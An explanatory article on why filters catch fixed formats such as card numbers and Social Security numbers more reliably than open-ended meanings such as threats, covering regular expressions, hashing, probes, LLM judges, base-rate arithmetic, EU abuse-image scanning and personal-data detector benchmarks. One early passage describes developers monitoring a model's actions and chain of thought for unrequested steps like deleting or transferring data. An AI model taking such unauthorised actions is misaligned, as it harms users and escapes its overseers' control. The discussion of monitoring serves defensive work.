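# Why filters catch structured formats and miss open-ended meanings

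## What is a filter, and how is its success measured?

A filter is a program that examines an item, such as a document, a message or an image, and passes it, blocks it or sends it for review. Email services have used filters against spam for decades. Companies that build AI models now use them to clean the text a model learns from, to screen users' requests and the model's answers, and to find customers who misuse the model. Some of what these companies look for has a fixed form, such as a payment card number, an email address or a copy of a known illegal image. Threats, frauds and lies have no fixed form, because they are defined by what they mean or do. Filters find card numbers far more reliably than threats, which limits how much an AI system's safety can depend on them.

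### Where developers put filters

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's language models, describes filters in several places. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, and the earliest filters are applied to that existing text. OpenAI ran Astra's training data through a pipeline that, among other things, reduced the personal information in it. In its summary of the model's training content for the EU AI Act, OpenAI also lists quality filtering, the removal of duplicates and safety filtering. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI used classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists data filtering among the methods meant to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of a model altogether. No user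 is waiting for an answer at this stage, and wrongly removing one page out of billions does little harm.

Filters on prompts (what the user sends to the model) and outputs (what the model sends back) run while the user waits. OpenAI scans the messages in Astra conversations for dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity content and blocks responses that violate its policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a gentler alternative. When a filter detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt that steer it toward a different answer.

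A filter may also check the model's own conduct. OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the text the model writes before it answers, for steps the user didn't ask for, such as deleting or transferring data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats such unauthorised action as a separate danger from misuse by people. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set, whether or not anyone is checking. A misaligned system can do harm even when no user is malicious.

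The last place a filter can look is an account's record of use. OpenAI gives accounts that reach set levels of risk a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which helps it find conduct that breaks the rules "only in aggregate". The company gives the example of an automated influence campaign. A single post from such a campaign may look like any other post about politics.

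### How the main kinds work

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists blocklists, hash matching, classifiers and reasoning models among the tools the company applies to users' content and behaviour. These tools differ a good deal in what they need in advance.

A word list, or blocklist, filter needs only a list of words, and it flags any message that contains one of them. If "kill" is on the list, the filter will flag a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, but it will pass a message that spells the word "k1ll".

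Hash matching finds copies of known files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. A service can therefore compare the hash of an upload with a database of hashes without keeping the original files. Anthropic uses this method to check uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material. An ordinary hash changes completely when someone alters a single pixel, so image-matching systems often use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike. With either kind of hash, a newly made picture doesn't match anything in the database.

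A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. A programmer can write "four groups of four digits, with or without spaces between them" in one line of code, and the program will find every string that matches, including card numbers that appear on no list. It will also find order numbers that have sixteen digits.

All of these apply rules that a person wrote. A named-entity recogniser, which marks the names of people, organisations and places in text, learns from examples instead. Developers train it on sentences with hand-labelled names, and it learns to use the neighbouring words as evidence. For example, the words "called back" after "Jordan" suggest a person, while "we flew to" before it suggests a country.

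A trained classifier usually sorts whole items. Its developers collect labelled examples, such as several thousand threatening messages and several thousand harmless ones, and adjust the numbers inside the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new message a score, usually between 0 and 1. Because it learns from examples rather than a written rule, it can catch a threat in words that no list contains, but it may well give a low score to a kind of threat that was missing from the examples.

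A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state instead of its text. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes rows of numbers called activations. The simplest probe, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues define it in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), multiplies each number in a row by a learned weight, adds up the products, and averages the sums over all the tokens. Averaging can dilute the effect of one harmful sentence in a long document, so other designs use the score of the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) adds that a probe can score every token as the model writes, so a developer can stop an answer before it is finished.

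Finally, a developer can use a second language model as a judge. The developer writes instructions and attaches the item to be checked, and a program extracts the verdict from the model's reply. OpenAI's judge for Astra, which the company calls a safety reasoner, decides which part of a written taxonomy of threats, if any, a response falls under. When OpenAI released safety policies for teenage users, it observed that such classifiers depend on clear definitions, which developers find hard to write. Judges are also expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost.

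### A card number and a threat

A payment card number is a structured format, text that anyone can recognise by its form alone. It usually has sixteen digits, the opening digits identify the issuer, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. A program can test all of this without knowing who wrote the number, in what language, or why.

A threat is a semantic category, which means people define it by what it means or does. The message "I'll be outside your school at three" is an offer of a lift when a father sends it to his daughter, but it is a threat when it comes from a man whom a court has ordered to stay away from her. Because the text is identical in both cases, a filter whose only input is the message must classify them the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them.

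The information that decides a case can be in different places. For the card number, it is in the string itself. Whether "I'm going to destroy you tonight" is a threat often depends on the surrounding text, since the previous twenty messages may be about a chess match. Judging the message about the school requires facts outside the text, namely who the sender is and what a court has ordered. If a seller writes that a car's brakes are fine when they are not, whether that was a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the seller believed.

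The information needed to answer a filter's question may be in the string itself, the surrounding text, outside facts, or a person's mind. These form a rough scale, and the idea to test is that filtering gets harder along it because the filter has less of the information it needs. The scale ranks questions, not topics. "Is this a card number?" is at the easy end, while "Is this card number stolen?" depends on outside facts, even though the digits are the same. OpenAI's account of how it handles violence in ChatGPT is consistent with this idea. OpenAI writes that a single message can seem harmless while a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations suggests something worse, and that trained staff review flagged cases because automated systems may miss intent.

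That is a company's description of its own procedures, though, and the idea could be wrong in several ways. A string may contain everything needed and still get past a filter if the sender has written it in code. A state of mind may leave regular traces in a person's wording, or in a model's activations, where a probe could detect them. Or the difference in how well filters catch card numbers and threats may depend more on vague definitions, too few labelled examples, or the rarity of threats than on where the information lies.

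### Recall, precision and the base rate

Rarity needs some arithmetic. A filter that produces scores also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an item. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, from the company's machine-learning course, uses two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5 the filter flags both, and with the threshold at 0.95 it flags only the 0.99 email. Once the threshold is fixed, each item ends in one of four ways. The filter flags a harmful item (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative); it flags a harmless item (a false positive) or passes it (a true negative). Three measures follow from the counts:

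- recall = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items
- false positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items
- precision = harmful items flagged ÷ all items flagged

The base rate is the share of harmful items among everything that passes through the filter.

All of these measures require knowing which items are harmful. In live use nobody knows this, because the items a filter misses go unnoticed, so developers estimate recall on test sets that people have labelled. People rarely dispute the labels for card numbers, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a message is a threat, and the measured recall then depends partly on whose labels the developer used.

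Suppose that a model receives 1,000,000 requests and that 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5% catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 5,000. Of the roughly 5,095 flagged requests, 95 are harmful, so precision is about 2%. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged request, finding those 95 takes about 170 hours.

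Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter classifies correctly, does not show this. The filter in the example has an accuracy of 99.5%, but a program that passed every request without checking it would score 99.99%. For this reason, Google advises against using accuracy as a measure for heavily imbalanced data.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter from the example. The rows around it show the same filter with a lower or higher threshold, using invented but plausible figures.

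| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 2% | 99 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| As in the example | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | about 500 | 14% |

The higher threshold avoids flagging about 4,500 harmless requests but lets 15 more harmful ones through. Whether that is better depends on how much harm those 15 could cause and on what happens to users whose harmless requests are flagged, which could be anything from a pause of a few seconds to a closed account. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned users that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

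The general relation, with *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, is:

precision = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, harmless items so outnumber harmful ones that precision depends mainly on *f*. To reach even 50% precision in the example at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 10,500. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson likewise concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. The formula also shows that precision depends on the base rate as well as the filter, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. At a base rate of 8%, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) adopts for its tests of language-model monitors, the filter from the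 example would have a precision of 94%.

Developers avoid part of the problem by running filters in sequence. In what Kramár and colleagues call a cascading classifier, a probe that uses little compute scores every item. The system passes items that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model that uses more compute. In OpenAI's version for Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations on dangerous topics, and the safety reasoner then evaluates them.

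Running filters in sequence helps because the later filter works at a much higher base rate. Among the 5,095 flagged requests in the example, nearly 2% are harmful, compared with 0.01% of the original million. Suppose a judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% examines only those flagged requests. It keeps about 86 of the 95 harmful requests and about 50 of the 5,000 harmless ones, which raises precision to 63% but misses about nine harmful requests that the first filter caught. This calculation is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the earlier filter's. The first filter flagged those 5,000 harmless requests because they resembled harmful ones, so the judge will probably flag more than 1% of them.

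## Why are structured formats easy to detect?

Most structured formats exist so that machines can read them. A payment terminal has to accept or refuse a card number quickly, and a mail server has to find the part of an address that gives the destination. The engineers who designed these formats therefore fixed the permitted characters, their order and often their number. They kept the rules short because thousands of companies would have to program them. A filter can use the same rules to detect these formats in text, although the engineers didn't design them for that purpose.

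The rules also constrain anyone who wants to get past the filter. A card number with one digit changed no longer works, whereas someone making a threat can swap a few words and still convey it. The sender can disguise the number, for instance by spelling out the digits, but the recipient must be able to recover the original sixteen digits.

### Finding a card number

This regular expression finds most sixteen-digit card numbers:

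`\b(\d{4}[ -]?){3}\d{4}\b`

`\d` stands for any digit, and `{4}` means four of them in a row. The square brackets match a space or a hyphen, and the question mark makes that separator optional. The `{3}` repeats everything in the parentheses three times, and then the last four digits follow. The `\b` at each end marks the edge of a word or number, so the program won't pick sixteen digits out of the middle of a longer string. The program only has to keep track of its place in the pattern as it reads. American Express cards need a second pattern because they have fifteen digits in groups of four, six and five, but there are few such exceptions.

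Matching the pattern shows only that there are sixteen digits. The check digit is a further test. Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, devised the calculation in the 1950s to catch copying errors. For the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 it works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. This turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s.
2. If any doubled digit has reached 10 or more, subtract 9 from it. None has here.
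3. Add everything up: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of ten, as 30 is.

If someone types the last digit as 2, the total becomes 31 and the number fails. The checksum catches every error in a single digit, and every swap of two neighbouring digits except between 09 and 90. It is much less useful for telling whether a string is a card number. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total a multiple of ten, so a random sixteen-digit number passes one time in ten.

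The opening digits also help identify card numbers, since Visa numbers begin with 4 and Mastercard numbers begin with 51 to 55 or with 2221 to 2720. Together these ranges cover 20% of all sixteen-digit strings. Of a million random ones, 200,000 would pass the prefix test, and about 20,000 of those would also pass the checksum. In ordinary text, the length probably rules out more numbers than either test, since phone numbers, dates and prices don't have sixteen digits. But real numbers aren't random. If a shop numbers its orders upward from 4000 0000 0000 0000, every order passes the prefix test and one in ten also passes the checksum.

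A filter for that shop could also require a word such as "card" or "Visa" nearby. Some formats depend on such words more than others. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) treats the format of an email address as often enough, but counts a string of digits as a bank account number only if the text around it mentions something like banking or payments. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel a public dataset under definitions of this kind. For five types of identifier, including card and passport numbers, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the dataset's original labels. One was the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the dataset counts as containing a passport number. A word naming the type of identifier appeared in 54% of the examples that both sets of labels accepted, but in only 0.24% of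 those that the new labels rejected.

That contrast arises partly because the definitions instructed the model to look for context. Hsu and Berlin used two other language models to judge a sample of the rejected examples, and their judgments matched the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. So even when an identifier has a fixed form, careful readers can disagree about whether the form is enough evidence.

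Extra tests can also lower recall. Hsu and Berlin leave the checksum out of their detector and suggest that a later program apply it, partly because a company may still want to know about a card number that someone has partly masked. Even a string that passes every test may not be a real card number. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 has the right length, a Visa prefix and a valid check digit, and it would still pass if "my credit card number is" came before it. But it belongs to nobody, because payment companies publish it for programmers to use in testing their software.

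### Matching files that someone has already judged

A photograph has no fixed syntax, and deciding whether it shows the abuse of a child requires interpreting its meaning. Hash matching doesn't require that decision for every upload, because an analyst made it before adding the original image to the database.

An exact hash matches only unaltered copies of a file, but it almost never matches a different file. MD5 hashes, for example, are 128 bits long, so two different files have about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of sharing one by accident.

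Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to a picture. In one simple version, the program shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. In each row, it compares every square with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a hash of 64 bits. Resizing or compressing the picture changes only a few of these bits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half of them. The developer decides how many bits can differ for two pictures to count as a match.

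The tolerance greatly affects how often unrelated pictures match. Suppose the database holds a million hashes and the bits of unrelated pictures behave like coin tosses. An unrelated picture then matches something in the database about once in 220,000 times with a tolerance of six bits, and about once in 100 times with a tolerance of ten. Real pictures have features such as skies and faces in common, so accidental matches would probably be more frequent. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft system that many companies use, has a much longer hash, but its users face the same trade-off between missing altered copies and flagging innocent pictures.

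### Known images, new images and grooming

The European Union has argued for years over whether companies may scan private messages for child sexual abuse. The case is useful here because companies look for three things: known images, which are already in a database; new images, which aren't; and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) compiles figures from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo, along with claims by the makers of detection tools. Thorn, in the table below, is a US non-profit that builds such tools.

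| Task | What the filter has to establish | Errors claimed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | Whether the file matches one in a database | PhotoDNA: at most 1 false positive in 50 billion. Google's hash matching: reviewers did not confirm 1.14% of flagged items in 2023 and 0.54% in 2024 |
| New images | Whether the picture shows the abuse of a child | Thorn's classifier: 99% precision at one setting |
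| Grooming | Whether an adult is seeking to abuse a child | Yubo: moderators took no action on 20% of flagged cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024; the figures also cover new images |

The error rates rise broadly in line with the working idea, but they don't measure the same thing. The PhotoDNA figure comes from testing and is the share of all scanned items that the tool would wrongly flag. Google's figure is the share of flagged items that reviewers failed to confirm, which was 10 out of 1,834 in 2024. If Google's system wrongly flagged only one item in 50 billion, it would have had to scan about 500 billion items to make ten errors. Google didn't disclose how many it scanned. It seems likelier that the system used a looser tolerance, or that reviewers disagreed with the analyst who had put an image in the database. Meta reported an error rate of 0.12% for 2024, but it counted only decisions it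 had reversed, so mistakes that users never appealed were unlikely to be included.

Thorn's 99% precision can't be assumed for ordinary private messages. The Commission treats it as equivalent to a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the two match only if about 9% of the items checked are harmful, assuming the classifier catches them all. Private messages contain a far smaller share. Microsoft identified about 26,000 items of abuse material among the 9.6 billion it processed in 2024, or 0.00027%. At that rate, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 9.6 million harmless items, so its precision would be below 0.3% even if it caught all 26,000 harmful ones. Actual precision could be higher, because Microsoft counted only the material it found, and a company could raise the threshold or check only accounts already under suspicion.

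The Commission quotes an "accuracy" of 87% for Yubo's grooming detection. Yubo defines this as the share of flagged cases that moderators confirmed, which is precision. Yubo doesn't report recall in these figures, so we don't know how many approaches to children its filter missed. Yubo is also popular with teenagers, and grooming is presumably more common there than in most people's email, which would give the same filter higher precision on Yubo.

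Hash matching can't find new pictures, so it can be excellent at recognizing known ones and still miss most of what is circulating. Image generators make this worse. NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child abuse, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before.

Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, disputes the Commission's reading of its data. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he objects to "significant error rates" and to the lack of a link between scanning and convictions. His later article, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), reports that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The complaint about errors fits Yubo's figures much better than Google's, since reviewers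 confirmed more than 99% of Google's matches in 2024. The Commission concedes that its data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning is proportionate, though it sees no sign that the scanning is disproportionate.

EU law treats known images differently from new images and suspected grooming. The earlier temporary permission to scan expired on 3 April 2026, and in July Parliament revived a bill it had rejected in March (Stan, 2026, *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*). Under the resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it, but a match with a known image doesn't need this confirmation. The regulation doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient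 can read.

Under its rules on text, a scanning tool may detect patterns that point to abuse, but it must not be "able to deduce the substance of the content". For grooming, the European Parliament and Council limit companies to indicators and risk factors such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. Those are facts about the people in the conversation, and the messages may not contain them. The rule protects privacy, but it also prevents the filter from using much of the evidence a human moderator would use. A language model that reads the whole conversation and judges what the adult wants probably could not comply.

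This regulation runs until 3 April 2028, and in early December 2026 the permanent law was still under negotiation. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable, according to which at least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others supported searches for both kinds of image, and some would allow only known ones. Parliament also wanted to allow searches only for known images, and to require prior approval for searches aimed at specific users. Negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, considered that far from certain. Reuter also reported that the Irish Council presidency had reopened the question of encryption by proposing that the rules on voluntary scanning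 no longer explicitly protect it.

### Where the form runs out

Some formats have very little redundancy. A US Social Security number has nine digits and no check digit. The rules exclude a few values, such as numbers beginning with 000, 666 or 9, but about 89% of all nine-digit strings satisfy them. By comparison, 2% of sixteen-digit strings satisfy the rules for the two card brands. A filter therefore needs other evidence that a nine-digit string is a Social Security number, usually a label such as "SSN".

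*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows how well detectors work when the label isn't where the filter looks for it. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, that researchers use to test document-sorting programs. Human annotators marked 2,342 Social Security numbers in the collection, many of them on old résumés and employment forms. Larson and Leach then ran four widely available detectors on 1,773 of the annotated documents. Presidio, an open-source tool, found 97% of the Social Security numbers, Google's detector found 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%.

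The missed numbers were often easy for a person to recognise. On some forms, the words "Social Security #" headed a column, far above the number. In some biographical sketches, the number followed a name in parentheses, with no label. A reader can use the page layout or knowledge of what employers used to put in such documents, but a detector that searches the neighbouring words finds nothing to identify the number. Larson and Leach measured only recall, so part of Presidio's lead may come from flagging more nine-digit numbers that aren't Social Security numbers.

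In the same audit, recognising a format was sometimes not enough to identify the private information. A date of birth looks like any other date. Of the four detectors, only Google's had an option to find dates of birth, and it found 82% of them. The detectors that recognised addresses didn't distinguish an employee's home from the employer's office, which was the distinction that mattered for privacy. More capable systems aren't necessarily better at finding the formats themselves. Larson and Leach cite a 2026 evaluation in which language models were worse at finding Social Security numbers than a pattern-based baseline.

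With passwords and access keys, by contrast, filters find most of the real ones but also flag many strings that only look like them. OpenAI (2026) reports results on CredData in the model card for its Privacy Filter, a small language model that marks personal data and credentials in text. CredData is a collection of computer code in which people labelled which of the many credential-like strings were real. The filter's recall was 0.965, but its precision was 0.747, so about a quarter of the tokens it flagged weren't part of a real credential. OpenAI lists sample credentials, placeholders and hashes among the strings the filter tends to flag by mistake.

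The string alone may not contain enough information for the filter to avoid this. Forty random-looking characters may be a key to a company's servers or a hash that identifies one version of a file. The line `password = "changeme"` is harmless in a tutorial and a serious mistake in the settings of a live server. Nearby code often helps, and OpenAI trained the filter to tell real secrets from fake ones, but a key looks the same after its owner cancels it. The precision figure also applies only to CredData. Precision on ordinary code could be lower because there are fewer real credentials to find, or higher because there are fewer convincing imitations. Some services now issue access keys with a recognisable prefix, which makes them easier to find but doesn't show whether they still work.

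A program can identify a string by its form alone only when the string's definition depends on nothing else. An email address is roughly any string that follows the rules for email addresses, so a program can detect one by checking those rules. But a Social Security number is a number that a US agency has assigned to somebody, and a working password is a string that some system will accept. Confirming either one requires checking a government register or a server, and a pattern can only shorten the list of strings to check.

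## How large is the gap in detecting personal data?

Personal data is information that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other information. Some of it, such as a Social Security number, has a fixed format. Names and addresses vary more in form, and details such as a job, an illness or a childhood memory may identify someone only when combined. Companies usually use one program to detect many types, so researchers can compare how well it detects each type in the same text. They find a gap between fixed formats and looser types, but its size depends heavily on the dataset, and names aren't always hard to detect.

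### Clean text and messy text

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) planted invented personal data in short English texts and ran three detectors on them. A clean set has 100 texts with ordinary punctuation and capitalization. A messy set has 560, 80 for each of seven problems, including typos, shorthand such as "ph:" for a phone number, chatty language, and run-on sentences without punctuation. A program inserted the names and numbers into sentence templates, so Zafar and Nowaczyk knew where every item was without having people label the texts.

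The three detectors work differently. spaCy is a free software library with a named-entity recogniser. Presidio uses patterns to find numbers and email addresses, but its default setup relies on spaCy for names and places. Qwen2.5-3B is a small language model, which Zafar and Nowaczyk asked to list the personal data in each text. They counted an item as found if the detector marked at least part of it and gave it the right type. The table shows recall on the clean texts, then on the messy ones.

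| Type of data | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security numbers | not covered | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.922 |
| IP addresses | not covered | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.863 |
| Email addresses | not tested | 1.000 → 0.952 | 1.000 → 0.938 |
| Phone numbers | not covered | 0.800 → 0.763 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Card numbers | not covered | 0.900 → 0.700 | 1.000 → 0.543 |
| Person names | 0.967 → 0.951 | 0.967 → 0.951 | 0.733 → 0.777 |
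| Locations | 0.725 → 0.457 | 0.725 → 0.457 | 0.938 → 0.471 |

Presidio's perfect scores are expected of a pattern, which still matches when the rest of the sentence has typos or missing commas, as long as the number itself keeps its usual form. The pattern fails when the item itself is written in an unusual way. Presidio missed card numbers with unusual spacing, phone numbers with an extension, and spelled-out email addresses such as "eugenewalker at example dot com". The string still contains the information in all of these cases, so a programmer could write a more forgiving pattern, though it would probably produce more false positives.

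Zafar and Nowaczyk's figures only loosely support the clear relationship they see between how rigid a format is and how well detectors cope with messy text. Presidio's recall fell by 20 points on card numbers, which have a rigid format, and by less than two points on names, which have none. Qwen did slightly better on names in the messy texts than in the clean ones, but the clean set has only 350 items across nine types, so a difference of a few points may be chance. The messy set is also less varied than its size suggests, because all 560 texts come from 56 templates.

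Qwen's two largest drops came mostly from wrong labels. It often called a card number a Social Security number, and tended to mark a street address and the city after it as a single address, so the city didn't count as a location. A program that masks everything personal would have hidden the data anyway. The label matters when a company treats the types differently. Hsu and Berlin note that a company may block tax numbers but only monitor phone numbers. They found similar confusions in two detectors built for personal data. One labelled a card number in a German sentence as a tax number, and the other labelled it as a phone number. Some of Qwen's failures would have exposed data under any policy. It returned an empty list for one chatty message containing a name and an email address, and 14 of its 560 answers on the messy set were too badly formed for a program to read.

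### Are names the hard case?

Names have no check digit and no fixed length, so one might expect them to be the hardest type to detect. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found exactly that when testing OpenAI's Privacy Filter on 32 datasets. Uppala's measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The Privacy Filter's average F1 was 0.78 on email addresses, 0.76 on phone numbers, 0.59 on account numbers, 0.49 on postal addresses and 0.40 on names. Uppala concludes that types with a regular structure are easier to detect.

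But these averages probably don't cover the same datasets. Twelve of the 32 datasets are general texts in twelve languages, where Uppala counted only people's names. The filter did badly on all twelve, with an F1 of 0.40 in English and about 0.03 in Ukrainian, and these results could lower the average for names but not for any other type. Uppala also gives separate scores by type for five datasets of personal data. Across those five, the average score is about 0.57 for names, 0.67 for phone numbers and 0.52 for postal addresses. In the financial documents among them, names scored highest.

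The results in *Mind the Gap* have the opposite bias. The software that generated its texts used ordinary English names such as William Stevenson, but made up cities such as Salaston and Kellieborough. spaCy's training data very likely included the names but can't have included the cities. When an invented city contained a first name, as in "East David", spaCy often labelled it as a person. The test therefore doesn't show that names are generally easier to detect than places.

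A neural network can miss most of the names in unfamiliar text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a network trained on one collection of medical notes found only 39% of the names in a different collection of nursing notes. Tools that look words up in dictionaries, and barely use the surrounding text, found 97%. These figures measure only recall, the share of names found, and not how often the tools flagged other words by mistake. A tool that flags every word on a list of names will also flag "Grace" and "Will" where they are ordinary words.

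Names can be nearly as easy to find as structured formats if the detector has most of them in a list or was trained on them. This complicates the idea that difficulty depends on where the deciding information lies. That "Stevenson" is a surname is a fact about the world rather than about its letters, but a developer can build many such facts into a detector in advance. Names become hard to detect when they are rare, unlike those in the training data, or identical to common words. OpenAI lists uncommon names and regional naming conventions among the things its filter may miss.

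### How the Privacy Filter uses clues

OpenAI released the Privacy Filter in April 2026, partly to clean the text that developers use to train models. OpenAI says it improves on pattern matching because it uses context. For example, it is meant to mask a private person's address but not a public one.

The company first trained a small language model in the usual way, to predict the next token. It then replaced the part of the model that predicts tokens with one that assigns labels. The labels cover eight kinds of personal data, such as private people's names, private phone numbers, account numbers and secrets (passwords and access keys). For each kind, the filter can mark a token as the beginning, inside or end of an item, or as a complete item. One more label means "none of these", which makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels. In "Call Ben Morgan today", if each word is one token, "Ben" should be labelled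 as the beginning of a private name and "Morgan" as its end, and the other two words should get the "none of these" label.

The model scores all 33 labels for every token. OpenAI then uses Viterbi decoding to choose the valid sequence of labels with the highest total score. Taking the highest-scoring label for each token separately could produce an impossible result, such as the end of a name that never began. Users can adjust the decoding so that the filter marks more text, which raises recall, or less, which raises precision.

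A model that writes text can use only the words before the current one. OpenAI removed that restriction from its filter, so each of the filter's eight layers combines information from up to 128 tokens on either side of the current token. The filter can therefore use the words "is my home landline number" when they follow a phone number.

To measure how much the filter depends on such words, OpenAI generated about 3,500 short English examples in three versions. One version has a clue just before the item ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), one has the clue just after it, and one has only the item. The filter's recall was as follows.

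| Type of data | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Names | 0.885 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| Private web addresses | 0.835 | 0.942 | 0.872 |
| Account numbers | 0.797 | 1.000 | 0.916 |
| Passwords and keys | 0.361 | 0.708 | 0.416 |
| Phone numbers | 0.318 | 0.919 | 0.574 |
| Dates | 0.220 | 0.894 | 0.496 |
| Postal addresses | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.368 |

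This is the most direct test of the working idea so far, because OpenAI changed only the surrounding text. A clue adds four points for email addresses, which contain nearly all the evidence the filter needs, but 60 points for phone numbers and 67 for dates. Names are much closer to email addresses than to phone numbers, probably because nearly all strings that look like "Emily Ross" are names.

The low figure for dates isn't really a failure, because by OpenAI's definition the filter should mark only dates of birth and other dates that identify a private person. Nobody could tell whether "07.08.2001" on its own is one of those or the date of a football match. A filter that flagged every date would have scored higher on this test but been worse in use.

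A lack of context can't be the main reason the filter misses postal addresses, because it still missed more than half of them when an unambiguous clue came immediately before. The clue's position also matters more than it would if the filter used the text on both sides equally. Recall on phone numbers was 0.919 with the clue before the number and 0.574 with the same kind of clue after it. This difference may come from the filter's original training, in which it used only earlier words.

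In another test, the filter's recall fell as the distance grew between a clue and the data it identified. The writer says early on that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and much later gives the value of "marigold". OpenAI thinks recall fell probably because the filter's training data had few examples of this sort. The filter's design may also limit how far away a useful clue can be. If information can travel 128 tokens at each of eight layers, a clue more than about 1,000 tokens away can't affect the result, even though the filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

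A filter that relies on clues can also be misled by false ones. OpenAI tested its filter on 178 texts with misleading clues, such as a gift card number introduced as "a dice-roll sequence", and recall was 0.687. The filter did find nearly all email and web addresses when OpenAI replaced their symbols with words or brackets, as in "[dot]". Recall was 0.976, although precision was only 0.561. Presidio's fixed pattern can't match spelled-out addresses at all.

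### Different definitions of personal data

On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset, OpenAI measured an F1 of 0.960 for the Privacy Filter. On SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations, its F1 was 0.545. The datasets differ in subject and in what they count as personal data. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question. If someone writes that their brother Mark has broken his leg, SPY doesn't label "Mark", so masking it is an error. For this reason, the filter's precision on SPY was only 0.414. Its recall was 0.795, partly because the dataset contains unusual kinds of account numbers.

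OpenAI then trained the filter further on examples from SPY. F1 rose to 0.879 with 1% of the training data and to 0.962 with 10%. The test texts had always contained enough information to tell the writer from other people, and the filter needed only some examples of SPY's policy to begin using it. Much of the apparent gap on SPY therefore arose because the filter had originally been trained on a different policy.

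Further training doesn't always work so well. Uppala trained a different model, XLM-RoBERTa, on the medical part of SPY and reached an F1 of only 0.477 with all of the roughly 3,600 training examples. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI scored individual tokens and Uppala scored whole items. Uppala also went through the data just three times, while OpenAI's best result with 10% of the data came on the 39th pass.

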